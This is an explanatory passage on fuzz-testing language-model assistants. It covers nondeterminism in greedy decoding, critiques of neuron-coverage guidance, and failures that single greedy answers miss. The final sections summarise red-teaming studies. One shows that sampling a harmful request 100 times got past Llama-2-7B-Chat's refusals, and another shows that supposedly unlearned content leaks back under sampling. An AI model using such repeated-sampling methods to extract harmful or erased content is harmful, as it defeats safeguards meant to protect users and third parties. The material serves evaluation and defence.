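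How often token choices changed depended heavily on numerical precision. In a comparison on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, with the same number of choices at each precision, 320 changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest nonzero change in the gap between the top two logits was 0.0625 in BF16, 0.0078 in FP16 and about 0.000001 in FP32.

Changing fewer than 1% of tokens affects many answers because each answer has many tokens. In BF16, a fine-tuned version of the small Qwen model changed its top token in 197 of about 30,000 choices, or 0.66%, on 256 school mathematics questions. Its answers averaged 119 tokens. If the changes were independent, about 54% of answers would contain at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the answers differed.

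### How often answers change in practice

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with vLLM, widely used open-source software for serving language models. They repeated each greedy test in 12 configurations, varying the GPU type (NVIDIA L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). In BF16, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave answers that differed between configurations on more than 90% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark MATH500. In FP32, it did so on 2.2% of them.

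Both the wording and the scores changed. The table gives standard deviations over the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
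| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on such a short test, so a deviation of 9 points means about three problems. The first two models are reasoning models, whose much longer answers give a change more chances to occur. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' top two tokens were often nearly tied. They varied the hardware as well as the batch size, so their 90% figure does not estimate what a tester would see by repeating a prompt on one server.

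According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum of the Thinking Machines article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the standard version of vLLM produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt.

Other tests have found much less variation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B with vLLM 0.11.0 and greedy decoding, alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer diverged from the original at token 58. It did not change in batches of 32 or 128 identical prompts, or in a batch of 128 different prompts. The divergence did not recur when Verma repeated the comparison five times. The test shows that batching can change a greedy answer, but one divergence on one prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

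Verma also tested gpt-oss-20b, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Across the batch conditions, it gave an average of 3.8 different answers to the prompt. A tiny numerical change might send a token through different weights, which would alter the calculation much more than rounding alone. Verma did not record which weights the model used, so this explanation is untested.

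Whether the problem appears can depend on the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two logits in about 54% of choices when texts were 256 tokens long. At 512 tokens, it never changed the gap at any batch size they tried. At 384 tokens, it changed the gap in about 54% of choices in batches of 8 or 16, but never in batches of 32. These results come from one model on one type of GPU, and the lengths at which batching has no effect will differ on other systems. A tester who checks only one prompt length could wrongly conclude that the target is stable.

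### Changes in the serving software

Two servers running the same model can use different attention kernels. Verma switched between two common sets, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and compared answers to 256 school mathematics questions. The text changed for 52% to 55% of the questions with Qwen3-8B, 43% with Mistral-7B and 39% with Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same kernels differed for only 0.86% of the questions.

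*Prefix caching* matters more for fuzzing. The server stores its intermediate results for a piece of text and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. Every request to the shop's assistant begins with the same instructions, so the server may use different arithmetic for the first request after a restart than for later ones. In Verma's tests, switching the cache on changed the text of 51.5% of answers from Qwen3-8B, 41.5% from Llama-3.1-8B and 30% from Mistral-7B.

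Most of these changes did not affect correctness. Verma also tested three models on five sets of 200 questions. Caching changed between 34% and 47% of the answers, but each model's average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

In a benchmark score, the changes from right to wrong nearly cancel those from wrong to right. A fuzzer records only the changes from right to wrong as failures, so at the same rates, 10,000 mutants would include 110 to 200 failures that depend on the state of the cache. Answers about a simple refund rule are probably more stable than answers to a mathematics problem, but the earlier example had only 10 true failures, so even a much lower rate would matter.

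### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is higher precision. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Neither method guarantees identical output, because smaller rounding errors can still change which token ranks first when two scores are nearly equal.

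Batch-invariant kernels address the cause by adding the terms in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three operations need new kernels: attention, matrix multiplication and a rescaling step called RMSNorm. The simplest design always computes a whole sum on one core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. With these kernels, the 1,000 runs produced one answer instead of 80 different ones.

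The open-source serving program vLLM already includes these kernels, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a similar program, that builds on the Thinking Machines kernels. Estimates of the slowdown depend on what is measured. A blog article, *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, puts the matrix multiplication kernel about 20% below the speed of NVIDIA's standard library, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty put the overall slowdown at about a factor of two. The guarantee of identical output covers only one combination of hardware and software, because a new GPU or library version can still change the order of addition.

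A server can also keep its fast kernels and correct their mistakes. LLM-42, a system from 2026, generates tokens with the fast kernels and checks them against a deterministic recalculation. If a token doesn't match, the server discards it and everything after it, then continues from the verified token. Most fast tokens are right, so rollbacks should be rare, but checking takes time. MarginGate, another 2026 system, saves some of that time by checking only tokens whose lead over the runner-up is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it made the answers of Llama-3.1-8B repeatable while checking 18.56% of tokens.

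Their own proposal is to train the model so that close ties become less common. They fine-tuned it with an extra penalty:

L = L_CE + λ × max(0, m − (z_1 − z_2))

Here L_CE is the ordinary training loss, z_1 and z_2 are the two highest logits, λ is the weight of the penalty, and m is the desired gap between the two logits. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. To choose m, the researchers measured how much batching changes the gap and set Q to the 99.9th percentile of those changes. They then set m = 2Q so that the top token would stay ahead even if its logit fell by Q and the runner-up's rose by Q.

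Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.06%. Smaller values of m reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer divergences. The method can't guarantee full repeatability, because the penalty discourages close ties without ruling them out. The benefit also did not carry over from mathematics to programming questions. Because the method changes the model under test, it makes sense for a tester only if the team intends to deploy the fine-tuned version.

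| Remedy | Repeatable across batches? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Nearly always | About twice the memory and time |
| LayerCast | Nearly always | Slower calculation, 34% less memory than FP32 |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Yes | Up to about twice the time |
| Checking and rollback | Yes, if it checks enough tokens | Recalculation of some or all tokens |
| Fine-tuning for wider gaps | No, only more often | 1.3 to 2.9 points of accuracy |

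A simpler option for testers who run the model on their own machine is to process one prompt at a time, with the cache off and the software unchanged. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty did roughly this in their control runs and never got a different token. This is slower because the GPU does much less work at once. Customers of a commercial service can't use any of these remedies unless the company offers them.

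### Changes that no kernel prevents

Even perfectly repeatable arithmetic helps only if the model and its input stay the same. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that a company offering a model over the internet can change it in ways users can't audit. If the shop's saved failure stops occurring in March, the company may have fixed the problem, replaced the model or moved it to different hardware.

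Assistants that use tools can also give different answers when the information they rely on changes. Suppose a store accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and a customer asks on day 29, "Can I still return my order?" The assistant looks up the delivery date and correctly answers yes. If a tester replays the question three days later, the answer should be no. A fuzzer that compares the new answer with the old one will report a false failure.

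Hydari and Iqbal match such sources of variation with ways to control them. For stored memories and retrieved documents, the tester can save the full text the model received and replay it. For live databases and websites, the tester can use a snapshot or return the tool outputs recorded during the original run. The shop would also have to fix the date. Timeouts are harder to control, since a slow database can make the assistant retry or take a different route even if the data is the same.

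If a mutated prompt makes the assistant look up a different order, the recorded outputs won't contain a result for it. A snapshot of the whole database can be queried for any order in it, so it suits fuzzing better, though recordings are enough for replaying a known failure.

### How instability affects a campaign

Phantom coverage gains can occur at temperature zero, as they do with random sampling. Suppose the assistant normally replies "You have 30 days from delivery", but under heavier load it writes a longer answer that also explains how to pack the item. A mutant that happens to run then may enter the corpus even though the mutation had no effect.

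Activation coverage is similarly unreliable, because rounding can push a neuron just over its threshold on one run and not on the next. Criteria that count activations above the highest reference value are especially vulnerable, since repeating the prompt that produced that maximum could give a value one rounding step higher. The tester can require a mutant to exceed the maximum by more than the variation between repeated runs.

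Batching can also keep failures from replaying. A fuzzer might send 32 mutants at once to save time, while a developer later replays each failure alone, which changes the batch size. If a failure disappears on replay, the tester should rerun it in the original batch before concluding that the oracle was wrong or the problem is fixed.

### Measuring stability before a campaign

Testers can estimate these effects by running unchanged seeds repeatedly. The shop could take 50 seeds of different lengths and run each 20 times, partly alone and partly alongside other prompts, at busy and quiet times of day. At five seconds per answer, the 1,000 runs take about 83 minutes if they run one after another. Three rates are worth recording:

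- the share of runs whose text differs from the most common answer to the same seed;
- the share in which the oracle's verdict differs from its usual verdict on that seed;
- the share that would have raised coverage if the fuzzer had treated the run as a new mutant.

The rates can differ widely. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 runs differ in wording, 40 would have raised coverage and 2 receive a different verdict. In a campaign of 10,000 mutants, the tester should then expect about 400 additions to the corpus that come from variation between runs rather than from the mutation, and about 20 verdicts that might change on another run. Those 400 additions are a reason to adjust the coverage criterion, for example by raising the minimum distance in an embedding criterion until repeated answers to the same seed rarely count as new.

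Rerunning each mutant before adding it to the corpus removes many of the remaining false gains. If 500 of the 10,000 mutants seem to raise coverage, confirming them takes 500 extra runs, or 5% more. The check can still fail because a near-tie may produce the unusual answer both times.

Twenty runs per seed are enough to detect frequent changes but not rare ones. An alternative answer that appears 5% of the time will be missing from all 20 runs in 36% of cases. The tester should also repeat a few seeds during and after the campaign. If these seeds produce the same answers all morning and different ones all afternoon, the company has probably changed something, and results from before and after the change should be counted separately.

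The tester should also rerun each failure several times. For each run, the fuzzer should save the usual settings along with the software version, numerical precision, batch settings, cache state and tool outputs, as far as the tester can see them. If the service returns token probabilities, the tester can check the first token where two answers differ. Nearly equal probabilities for the two competing tokens suggest that rounding caused the difference. The report should include a failure even if it appears in only 1 of 20 replays, and should state that rate, because the shop's customers send their questions to the same busy servers.

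## Does coverage guidance find more failures than random mutation?

In an experiment by Ren and colleagues, coverage-guided fuzzing found up to 29% more failures than random mutation from the same number of inputs. But measuring coverage took computing time, and the published timings suggest that random mutation could have found more failures than guided fuzzing in the same period. The gain was much smaller than in the "bad!" example, where guidance cut the expected number of tries by a factor of about a million. Guidance could help much less on these models because 16% of random mutants already caused a failure.

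### The fuzzing experiment

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned openly available models for four classification tasks: sorting news by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also used two text-generation tasks, translation and summarisation. The largest model, a version of Llama, had 7 billion parameters.

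Each campaign generated 10,000 mutants from 1,000 seeds. On the classification tasks, a mutant counted as a failure if it was close in meaning to the original but got a different label. The random baseline mutated only the original inputs and didn't measure coverage. The guided fuzzers also mutated any earlier mutant that had raised coverage without failing. Three of them each used one criterion, either neuron coverage (NC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC) or strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC). A fourth kept a mutant if it raised any of the three.

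| Strategy | Failures in 10,000 mutants | Gain over random | Time | Failures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 1,589 | | not given | |
| NC | 1,604 | 0.9% | 97 s | 16.5 |
| NBC | 1,815 | 14.2% | 115 s | 15.8 |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 13.3% | 157 s | 11.5 |
| All three | 2,045 | 28.7% | 265 s | 7.7 |

The combined fuzzer's failure rate was 4.56 percentage points higher than the random fuzzer's. In the introduction, Ren and colleagues report a gain of 3.35%, which matches none of the differences in their published results. They don't name the model or task behind the fuzzing counts. They repeated the fine-tuning five times and averaged the results, but they give no range for the fuzzing counts.

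By a rough calculation, if mutants failed independently of each other, chance alone would give the difference between two campaigns with the same strategy a standard deviation of about 52 failures. NC's gain of 15 is well within that, while NBC's gain of 226 is more than four standard deviations. But mutants of the same seed tend to pass or fail together. With ten mutants per seed and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard deviation rises to about 120, so NBC's gain is less than two standard deviations, while the combined gain of 456 is still more than three.

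NC may have done poorly because it was nearly saturated on BERT and T5 from the start, which would have made the guided fuzzer behave much like random mutation. Ren and colleagues don't give the threshold they used for fuzzing, but a threshold of 0.25 or 0.5 would have had this effect.

For translation and summarisation, the researchers measured the fall in BLEU, a score for how many word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Random mutation lowered BLEU by 7.11%, each of the three criteria alone by 7.56% to 7.94%, and all three together by 10.65%. But BLEU can fall even when the output is no worse. If synonyms change the input from "The shop refunds the customer" to "The shop repays the client", a good translation may share fewer words with the reference. A fuzzer that uses more synonyms would therefore lower BLEU even if the model made no more mistakes.

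### Equal inputs are not equal time

Ren and colleagues gave every strategy 10,000 mutants, regardless of how long the strategy took. At its measured failure rate, random mutation would need about 12,870 mutants to match the combined fuzzer's 2,045 failures. The combined fuzzer therefore finds failures faster only if measuring coverage adds less than 29% to the time each mutant takes. The limit is 14% for NBC and less than 1% for NC.

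The published table leaves out the time for random mutation, but the other times allow an estimate. A random campaign runs the same model on the same number of mutants without calculating coverage, so it should take no longer than the NC campaign's 97 seconds. At that speed, random mutation would find at least 4,300 failures in the 265 seconds the combined fuzzer took to find 2,045.

This estimate assumes that the published times are total running times, as the label "wall-clock time" suggests, but the accompanying text also calls them overhead. If they include only the time added by coverage, the combined fuzzer would outperform random mutation as long as the random campaign took more than about 15 minutes. The timings are also rough. SNAC took 37% longer than NBC although it needs less calculation, so software or hardware details must have affected them.

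On the generation tasks, the fuzzer needed 36 minutes with NC and 128 minutes with all three criteria. More time wouldn't change the comparison in the same way on these tasks, because the fall in BLEU is an average over mutants and doesn't grow with their number. The researchers note that larger batches, parallel calculation or faster hardware would reduce these times. These changes would also speed up random mutation, so the comparison depends on how much time coverage adds to each mutant.

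### What else could explain the gain

Ren and colleagues argue that coverage is a weak signal that grows stronger over many rounds of selection, so the search narrows to regions where errors are likely. This mechanism worked in the "bad!" example.

The experiment can't separate this mechanism from the simpler effect of accumulated edits. The guided fuzzers mutated their own mutants, whereas the random baseline always started from the original inputs. After four rounds of edits, a sentence is usually further from its original than after one, and the model may be more likely to misread it. The edits may also have changed the sentence's meaning, in which case a new label would be correct. A fuzzer that kept mutants at random could benefit from both effects without measuring coverage. The combined strategy would benefit most because it keeps at least as many kinds of mutant as any single criterion.

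The size of the gain from combining the three criteria is also puzzling. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the criteria capturing complementary aspects of the model's behaviour. But by the usual definitions, SNAC is one half of NBC, and any mutant that pushes a neuron above its highest reference value for the first time raises both. Adding SNAC to NBC should therefore never change which mutants the fuzzer keeps, so the combination amounts to NBC plus NC. NC alone found 15 more failures than random mutation, yet the combination found 230 more than NBC alone. NBC and NC might reinforce each other over many rounds, or the results might vary more between campaigns than can be seen from single counts.

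### Failing inputs raise coverage little more than noise

The same study includes a control directly relevant to whether coverage can guide a fuzzer toward failures. Earlier researchers had often shown that adding failure-causing inputs to a test set raises its coverage, but that result is hard to interpret because almost any new input can raise coverage.

Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. In one copy, they changed characters or words without affecting the model's label. In the other, an attack tool changed the text until the label was wrong. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the label of a question pair intact, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. They then added each set of copies to the originals and compared how much each set raised coverage.

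The failing copies raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones, averaged over all criteria and types of model. The abstract gives 0.32, the text gives 0.28, and averaging the entries in the published results table gives about 0.23. These discrepancies don't affect the conclusion, since all three values are tiny compared with the roughly 20 points by which each set of copies raised NBC.

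Although the average difference was small, failing copies raised coverage significantly more than harmless ones in 16 of 26 tests when Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on five subsamples. Some differences were also larger than the average. In decoder-only models, failing copies raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 by 4.1 points, compared with 1.9 for harmless ones. This may partly reflect how the researchers made the copies. An attack tool keeps editing until the label changes, so the failing copies may contain more edits.

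The control means that a rise in a fuzzer's coverage is mostly a sign of a new input and only weak evidence that the model is closer to a mistake. Ren and colleagues call the existing criteria largely a placebo for finding errors. They recommend designing new criteria that respond to errors and ignore harmless changes. These could perhaps use the queries, keys and values inside the attention modules, which their definition of a neuron leaves out.

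### Coverage works better as a measure of variety

The criteria were better at distinguishing varied test sets from repetitive ones than in the comparison with slightly altered copies. Ren and colleagues started with 2,500 inputs from one category, then added 2,500 more from either the same category or a different one. On Llama-2, the original set had an NBC of 31.3%. Adding inputs from the same category raised it to 32.7%, while adding inputs from a different category instead raised it to 45.0%. Across all models and criteria, the three sets ranked in the expected order by coverage in 30 of 33 cases.

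The paper gives a total of 44 successes in 56 cases for the comparison with altered copies, but its separate counts for classification and generation add up to 44 of 55.

The expected ranking is open to dispute. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined an earlier study of image classifiers that used the same kind of ranking. That ranking rested on the assumption that thousands of noisy copies of 100 images must be less varied than an ordinary test set of the same size. Kim and colleagues compared the neuron activation patterns these sets produced. By this measure, copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the variety of the full set, although copies of 100 similar images did not. A low coverage score for a set of copies might therefore be a mistake, depending on what the tester means by variety. This objection is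 weaker against the test with categories, where the inputs were all different to begin with.

Variety is useful for choosing tests even if it doesn't predict failures. Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to make choices such as which texts people should label. For example, a shop with 50,000 past chats and only enough staff to check 500 answers could use coverage to avoid choosing 500 near-identical questions about refunds.

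### The older dispute over neuron coverage

Researchers had argued about neuron coverage for several years, mostly in work on image classifiers, before they applied it to large language models. *DeepXplore* (2017) presented neuron coverage as a much better measure of thorough testing than code coverage. Even all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so more tests could still increase coverage.

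*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offered another explanation for the failures that coverage-guided tools were finding. Inputs that fool a network are spread throughout the finely divided space that structural coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are sparse. A tool built to search for wrong answers will find many of them and raise coverage as it does so, but coverage may contribute nothing to its success. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concluded that coverage is a weak indicator of robustness.

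Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption on a larger scale in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took two standard algorithms that alter images to cause errors, added higher neuron coverage as a further goal, and generated 2,095 test sets, containing over 200,000 images, for six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They then calculated 64 correlations between coverage and each of three properties of a good test set.

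| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds many errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Contains natural-looking inputs | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Produces a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. This may be partly due to the method, because an algorithm that has to raise coverage and cause an error at the same time must compromise between the two. A fuzzer that picks from random mutants doesn't have to make that compromise. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

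Yan and colleagues also studied the link between coverage and model quality in 2020, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) re-examined their work. Kim and colleagues reviewed this research and concluded that higher coverage doesn't always go with a better model, and that coverage is often less effective than adversarial methods, which search directly for wrong answers.

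#### The defence of NLC and its critics

Yuan, Pang and Wang responded to such criticism in 2023 with NLC, a layer-wise criterion. They accepted that the older criteria had serious faults. A threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output, and counting neurons one at a time ignores how they interact. They listed eight requirements for a better criterion, including describing how a layer's outputs are distributed and needing no hand-picked settings. Only NLC met all eight, and it outperformed the other criteria in their experiments.

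Kim and colleagues reply that NLC lacks properties that any coverage criterion needs. It has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. They also object that its value can fall as the test set grows, and that the variant NLC+ depends on the order of the tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set has exercised the neuron at least as much. NLC+ gives 62.5 if the tester runs the +5 and −5 tests first and 100 if they run them last.

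When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the lowest NLC value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total NLC value, so the other layers had little effect on it.

Yuan, Pang and Wang also used NLC to guide the mutation of images. Kim and colleagues, who criticise the rest of the defence, consider this experiment properly designed and agree that NLC could still be useful for generating tests. Ren and colleagues didn't try NLC-guided mutation on language models, because they limited their fuzzing experiment to the three criteria that need the least computation.

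#### A 2024 study of language models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They found clear differences in neuron coverage between ordinary questions and attacks on a model's safety training, and used activation patterns to tell the two apart with 93.61% average accuracy. In a preliminary test on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, they grouped hidden states for 200 queries of each of four kinds. Ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed in one group at every depth examined. Refused harmful requests and successful attacks shared a group in an early block but were in separate groups by the last block.

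These results are compatible with the small difference that Ren and colleagues measured. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary questions with attacks that contained unusual added text, so a coverage difference could come from the unusual wording as well as from the failure. Ren and colleagues controlled for wording by comparing failing inputs with harmless inputs altered in a similar way, and most of the difference disappeared.

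Recognising a known type of attack is also easier than guiding a search, because a detector can learn from examples of failures, while a fuzzer has to choose between prompts that haven't caused one yet. The fuzzer therefore needs a measure that changes before a failure occurs. Zhou and colleagues also propose using coverage to generate new test prompts, but their detector's accuracy is not evidence that coverage works for that purpose.

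### Feedback aimed at a particular failure

A fuzzer can also keep a prompt because it brought the model closer to a specific wrong answer. Suppose the shop's assistant replies "You have 30 days" to three prompts: the plain refund question, the same question with a remark about the weather, and the version about the aunt's kettle. A tester who can see token probabilities might find that the chance of "60" in place of "30" is 0.1% for the first two and 4% for the third. A criterion based on the answer text would treat all three as identical, and neuron coverage might favour the weather prompt because it contains new words. A criterion based on the probability of the wrong number would favour the kettle prompt, which leads to the Christmas failure.

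*NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a signal tied to the target failure can guide a search better than feedback from the model's responses. This finding fits the older criticism of neuron coverage, that coverage-guided tools succeeded because they searched directly for errors.

The drawback is that the tester has to name the failure in advance. If the fuzzer follows the probability of "60", it may ignore a prompt that makes "14" more likely. Following the probability of any wrong number would fix that, but the fuzzer would still miss an answer that gives the right period and then wrongly promises free return postage. The fuzzer may also use the rest of its budget on variations of the first failure it finds. Coverage doesn't depend on a named failure, so it can lead to problems that nobody expected. A tester could divide the budget between the two methods, or keep an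 archive of answer types, as in quality-diversity search, and follow a failure signal within each type.

### What a fair comparison needs

Developers of ordinary fuzzers have also struggled to show that one method beats another. Klees and colleagues examined published comparisons in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) and found that the starting files and the length of a campaign could change the result. In one earlier evaluation, AFL found no bugs in the program objdump after six hours, but longer runs seemed to give a different result. A method can start slowly and overtake another later, so a comparison should report the number of failures over time as well as the final count.

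Both methods should get the same computing time, including the time for coverage, validity checks and judges. For a commercial service, they should get the same budget in money or tokens. They should also start from the same seeds, and the tester should try more than one set. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) describes a framework that runs each fuzzer once with realistic sample files and once with an empty file, because users don't always have good seeds. For the shop, a second set could be a few questions written by someone who hasn't seen any customer chats.

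Fuzzing is random, so comparing fuzzers requires repeated campaigns. Klees and colleagues ran 30 per fuzzer, according to *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing evaluations. They recommend a statistical test such as the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the campaigns by result and checks whether one fuzzer's campaigns tend to rank higher. Three campaigns per fuzzer are too few for this test to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Even if all three guided campaigns beat all three random ones, the two-sided p-value is 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide six campaigns into two groups of three. With four campaigns per fuzzer, the p-value can be as low as 0.03. The tester should also report the size of the difference, since with enough campaigns even a trivial gain can be statistically significant.

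At the speeds Ren and colleagues report, 30 campaigns for each of their five strategies on the classification tasks would take about six hours if the reported times are total running times. With an assistant that needs five seconds per answer, 30 campaigns of 10,000 prompts take more than 17 days for a single strategy. A tester could use shorter campaigns, but these might miss failures that appear late.

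All strategies need the same oracle, but that alone doesn't make their failure counts comparable. A fuzzer that collects unusual answers may trigger more false alarms from a judge. People should therefore check a sample of reported failures from each strategy without knowing which strategy produced them. They should also check the prompts, since a fuzzer whose prompts drift further from the original question will seem to find more failures.

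The comparison should count distinct failures. The 2,045 misclassified mutants in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, for example, might come from 1,000 seeds or from 200 particularly fragile ones. Klees and colleagues recommend judging fuzzers by the bugs they find rather than by coverage alone. Kim and colleagues suggest introducing known faults and checking which tests detect them. A tester could train a copy of the shop's assistant to make ten small errors, such as giving the wrong refund period for Christmas presents, and record how long each strategy takes to find them. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, but the tester would know exactly how many there are.

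To find out whether coverage itself helps, the tester also needs more than one baseline.

| First strategy | Second strategy | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mutate only the original seeds | Also keep some mutants at random | Effect of repeated mutation |
| Also keep some mutants at random | Keep as many, chosen by coverage | Effect of coverage |
| Keep mutants chosen by coverage | Keep as many, chosen by closeness to a failure | Effect of aiming at a known failure |

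The comparison also needs to include current models. Ren and colleagues conclude that model size didn't weaken the criteria between 110 million and 7 billion parameters, but they base this on measurements of noise and variety, not on fuzzing. Fuzzing a model that reasons before it responds and writes long answers is a different problem from fuzzing a classifier that chooses between two labels. If random mutation causes a failure in 1 of 10,000 prompts instead of 1 in 6, guidance has far more room to help, but only if the criterion's value rises before the failure appears.

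## Which failures stay hidden when each prompt gets only one answer?

A greedy test checks one answer per prompt, so it can miss a failure that appears in only a few of the answers the model might give. The shop's assistant might state the right refund period in 999 of 1,000 sampled answers and a wrong one in the other. If the shop runs the assistant with sampling, some customers will get the wrong answer, but a campaign at temperature zero will record a pass.

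Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe this risk with a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that one sampled response shows a specified behaviour:

p(x) = P(B(o) = 1), with the output o drawn from the model's answers to prompt x

Here B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The value depends on the decoding settings, and under perfectly repeatable greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1.

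### A thousand prompts that all pass

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 prompts, each has an elicitation probability of 0.001 at the shop's normal settings, and every greedy answer is correct.

| Test or use | Answers | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per prompt | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| One sampled answer per prompt | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Three sampled answers per prompt | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
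| Ten million uses by customers | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | practically 100% |

Repeating the greedy test would not help, apart from the small numerical variations between runs.

Showing that one particular prompt can fail takes far more work. If each answer fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.001, that chance first reaches 95% at k = 2,995. Testing all 1,000 prompts this way would take almost three million answers, or about 173 days at five seconds each. A tester who only wants to know whether the assistant ever fails needs about 3,000 answers in total, because every prompt here is equally likely to fail.

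The average would be the same if one of the 1,000 prompts always failed and the rest never did. Ten million uses spread evenly across the prompts would again produce 10,000 failures. A test with greedy decoding would find that failure on its first pass.

This matters only if the deployed system samples its answers. If the shop runs its assistant at temperature zero, a greedy test measures what customers get, as long as the test and the live service produce the same numerical results.

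### Greedy failures that sampling rarely produces

A greedy test can also exaggerate a problem. Suppose a customer asks about a Christmas present, the assistant's reply starts with "You have", and the next token has these probabilities:

| Next token | Probability | Refund period in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | Wrong |
| 30 | 28% | Right |
| thirty | 22% | Right |
| until | 20% | Right ("until 30 days after delivery") |

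Greedy decoding always chooses "60", which is wrong. At a temperature of 1, 70% of sampled answers are right, because the three wordings of the correct period are together more likely than "60", though each is less likely on its own. If the mistake required two such choices in a row, only 9% of sampled answers would contain it, but the greedy answer would still always be wrong.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, look for a related pattern in mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They call a wrong greedy answer a *collapsed failure* if at least one of several sampled answers is right. One right answer in 16 samples is enough, even though the wrong greedy answer would then be typical of the model. A collapsed failure shows that the model can reach the right answer, but the tester needs the share of right answers to know whether customers would usually get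 it.

### What repeated sampling has found

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,024 sampled answers to a single harmful query. In every model tested, the average toxicity of the samples was significantly higher than that of the greedy answer. The method examines fixed prompts, so it doesn't show how rewording the query changes the result.

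A related problem affects *unlearning*, which is training meant to make a model forget particular information. *Leak@k* (2025) reports that most evaluations of unlearning use greedy decoding because it is repeatable, but that supposedly forgotten content comes back under sampling. In one example, the sensitive answer began with the token "1". After sampling that token, the model gave much higher probability to the next sensitive tokens, "3" and "years". Training may therefore have made only the first token unlikely, so that greedy decoding never chooses it but sampling it once can reveal the rest of the answer.

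Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attempt to disguise them. With one answer per request at a temperature of 0.8, none of their three automatic judging methods counted a single success. They then drew 100 answers per request at the same temperature and counted how many requests got at least one harmful answer:

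| Judging method | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The single answers were also sampled, so the increase comes from making more attempts, not from turning off greedy decoding. Some of the successes were incoherent text that counted only because it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

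More samples also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If its errors were independent, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at least one of 100 harmless answers for about 63% of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues had not validated their judges for this experiment, although the informal reading broadly agreed with the strictest judge. They tested one small, old model, so the percentages do not carry over to current systems.

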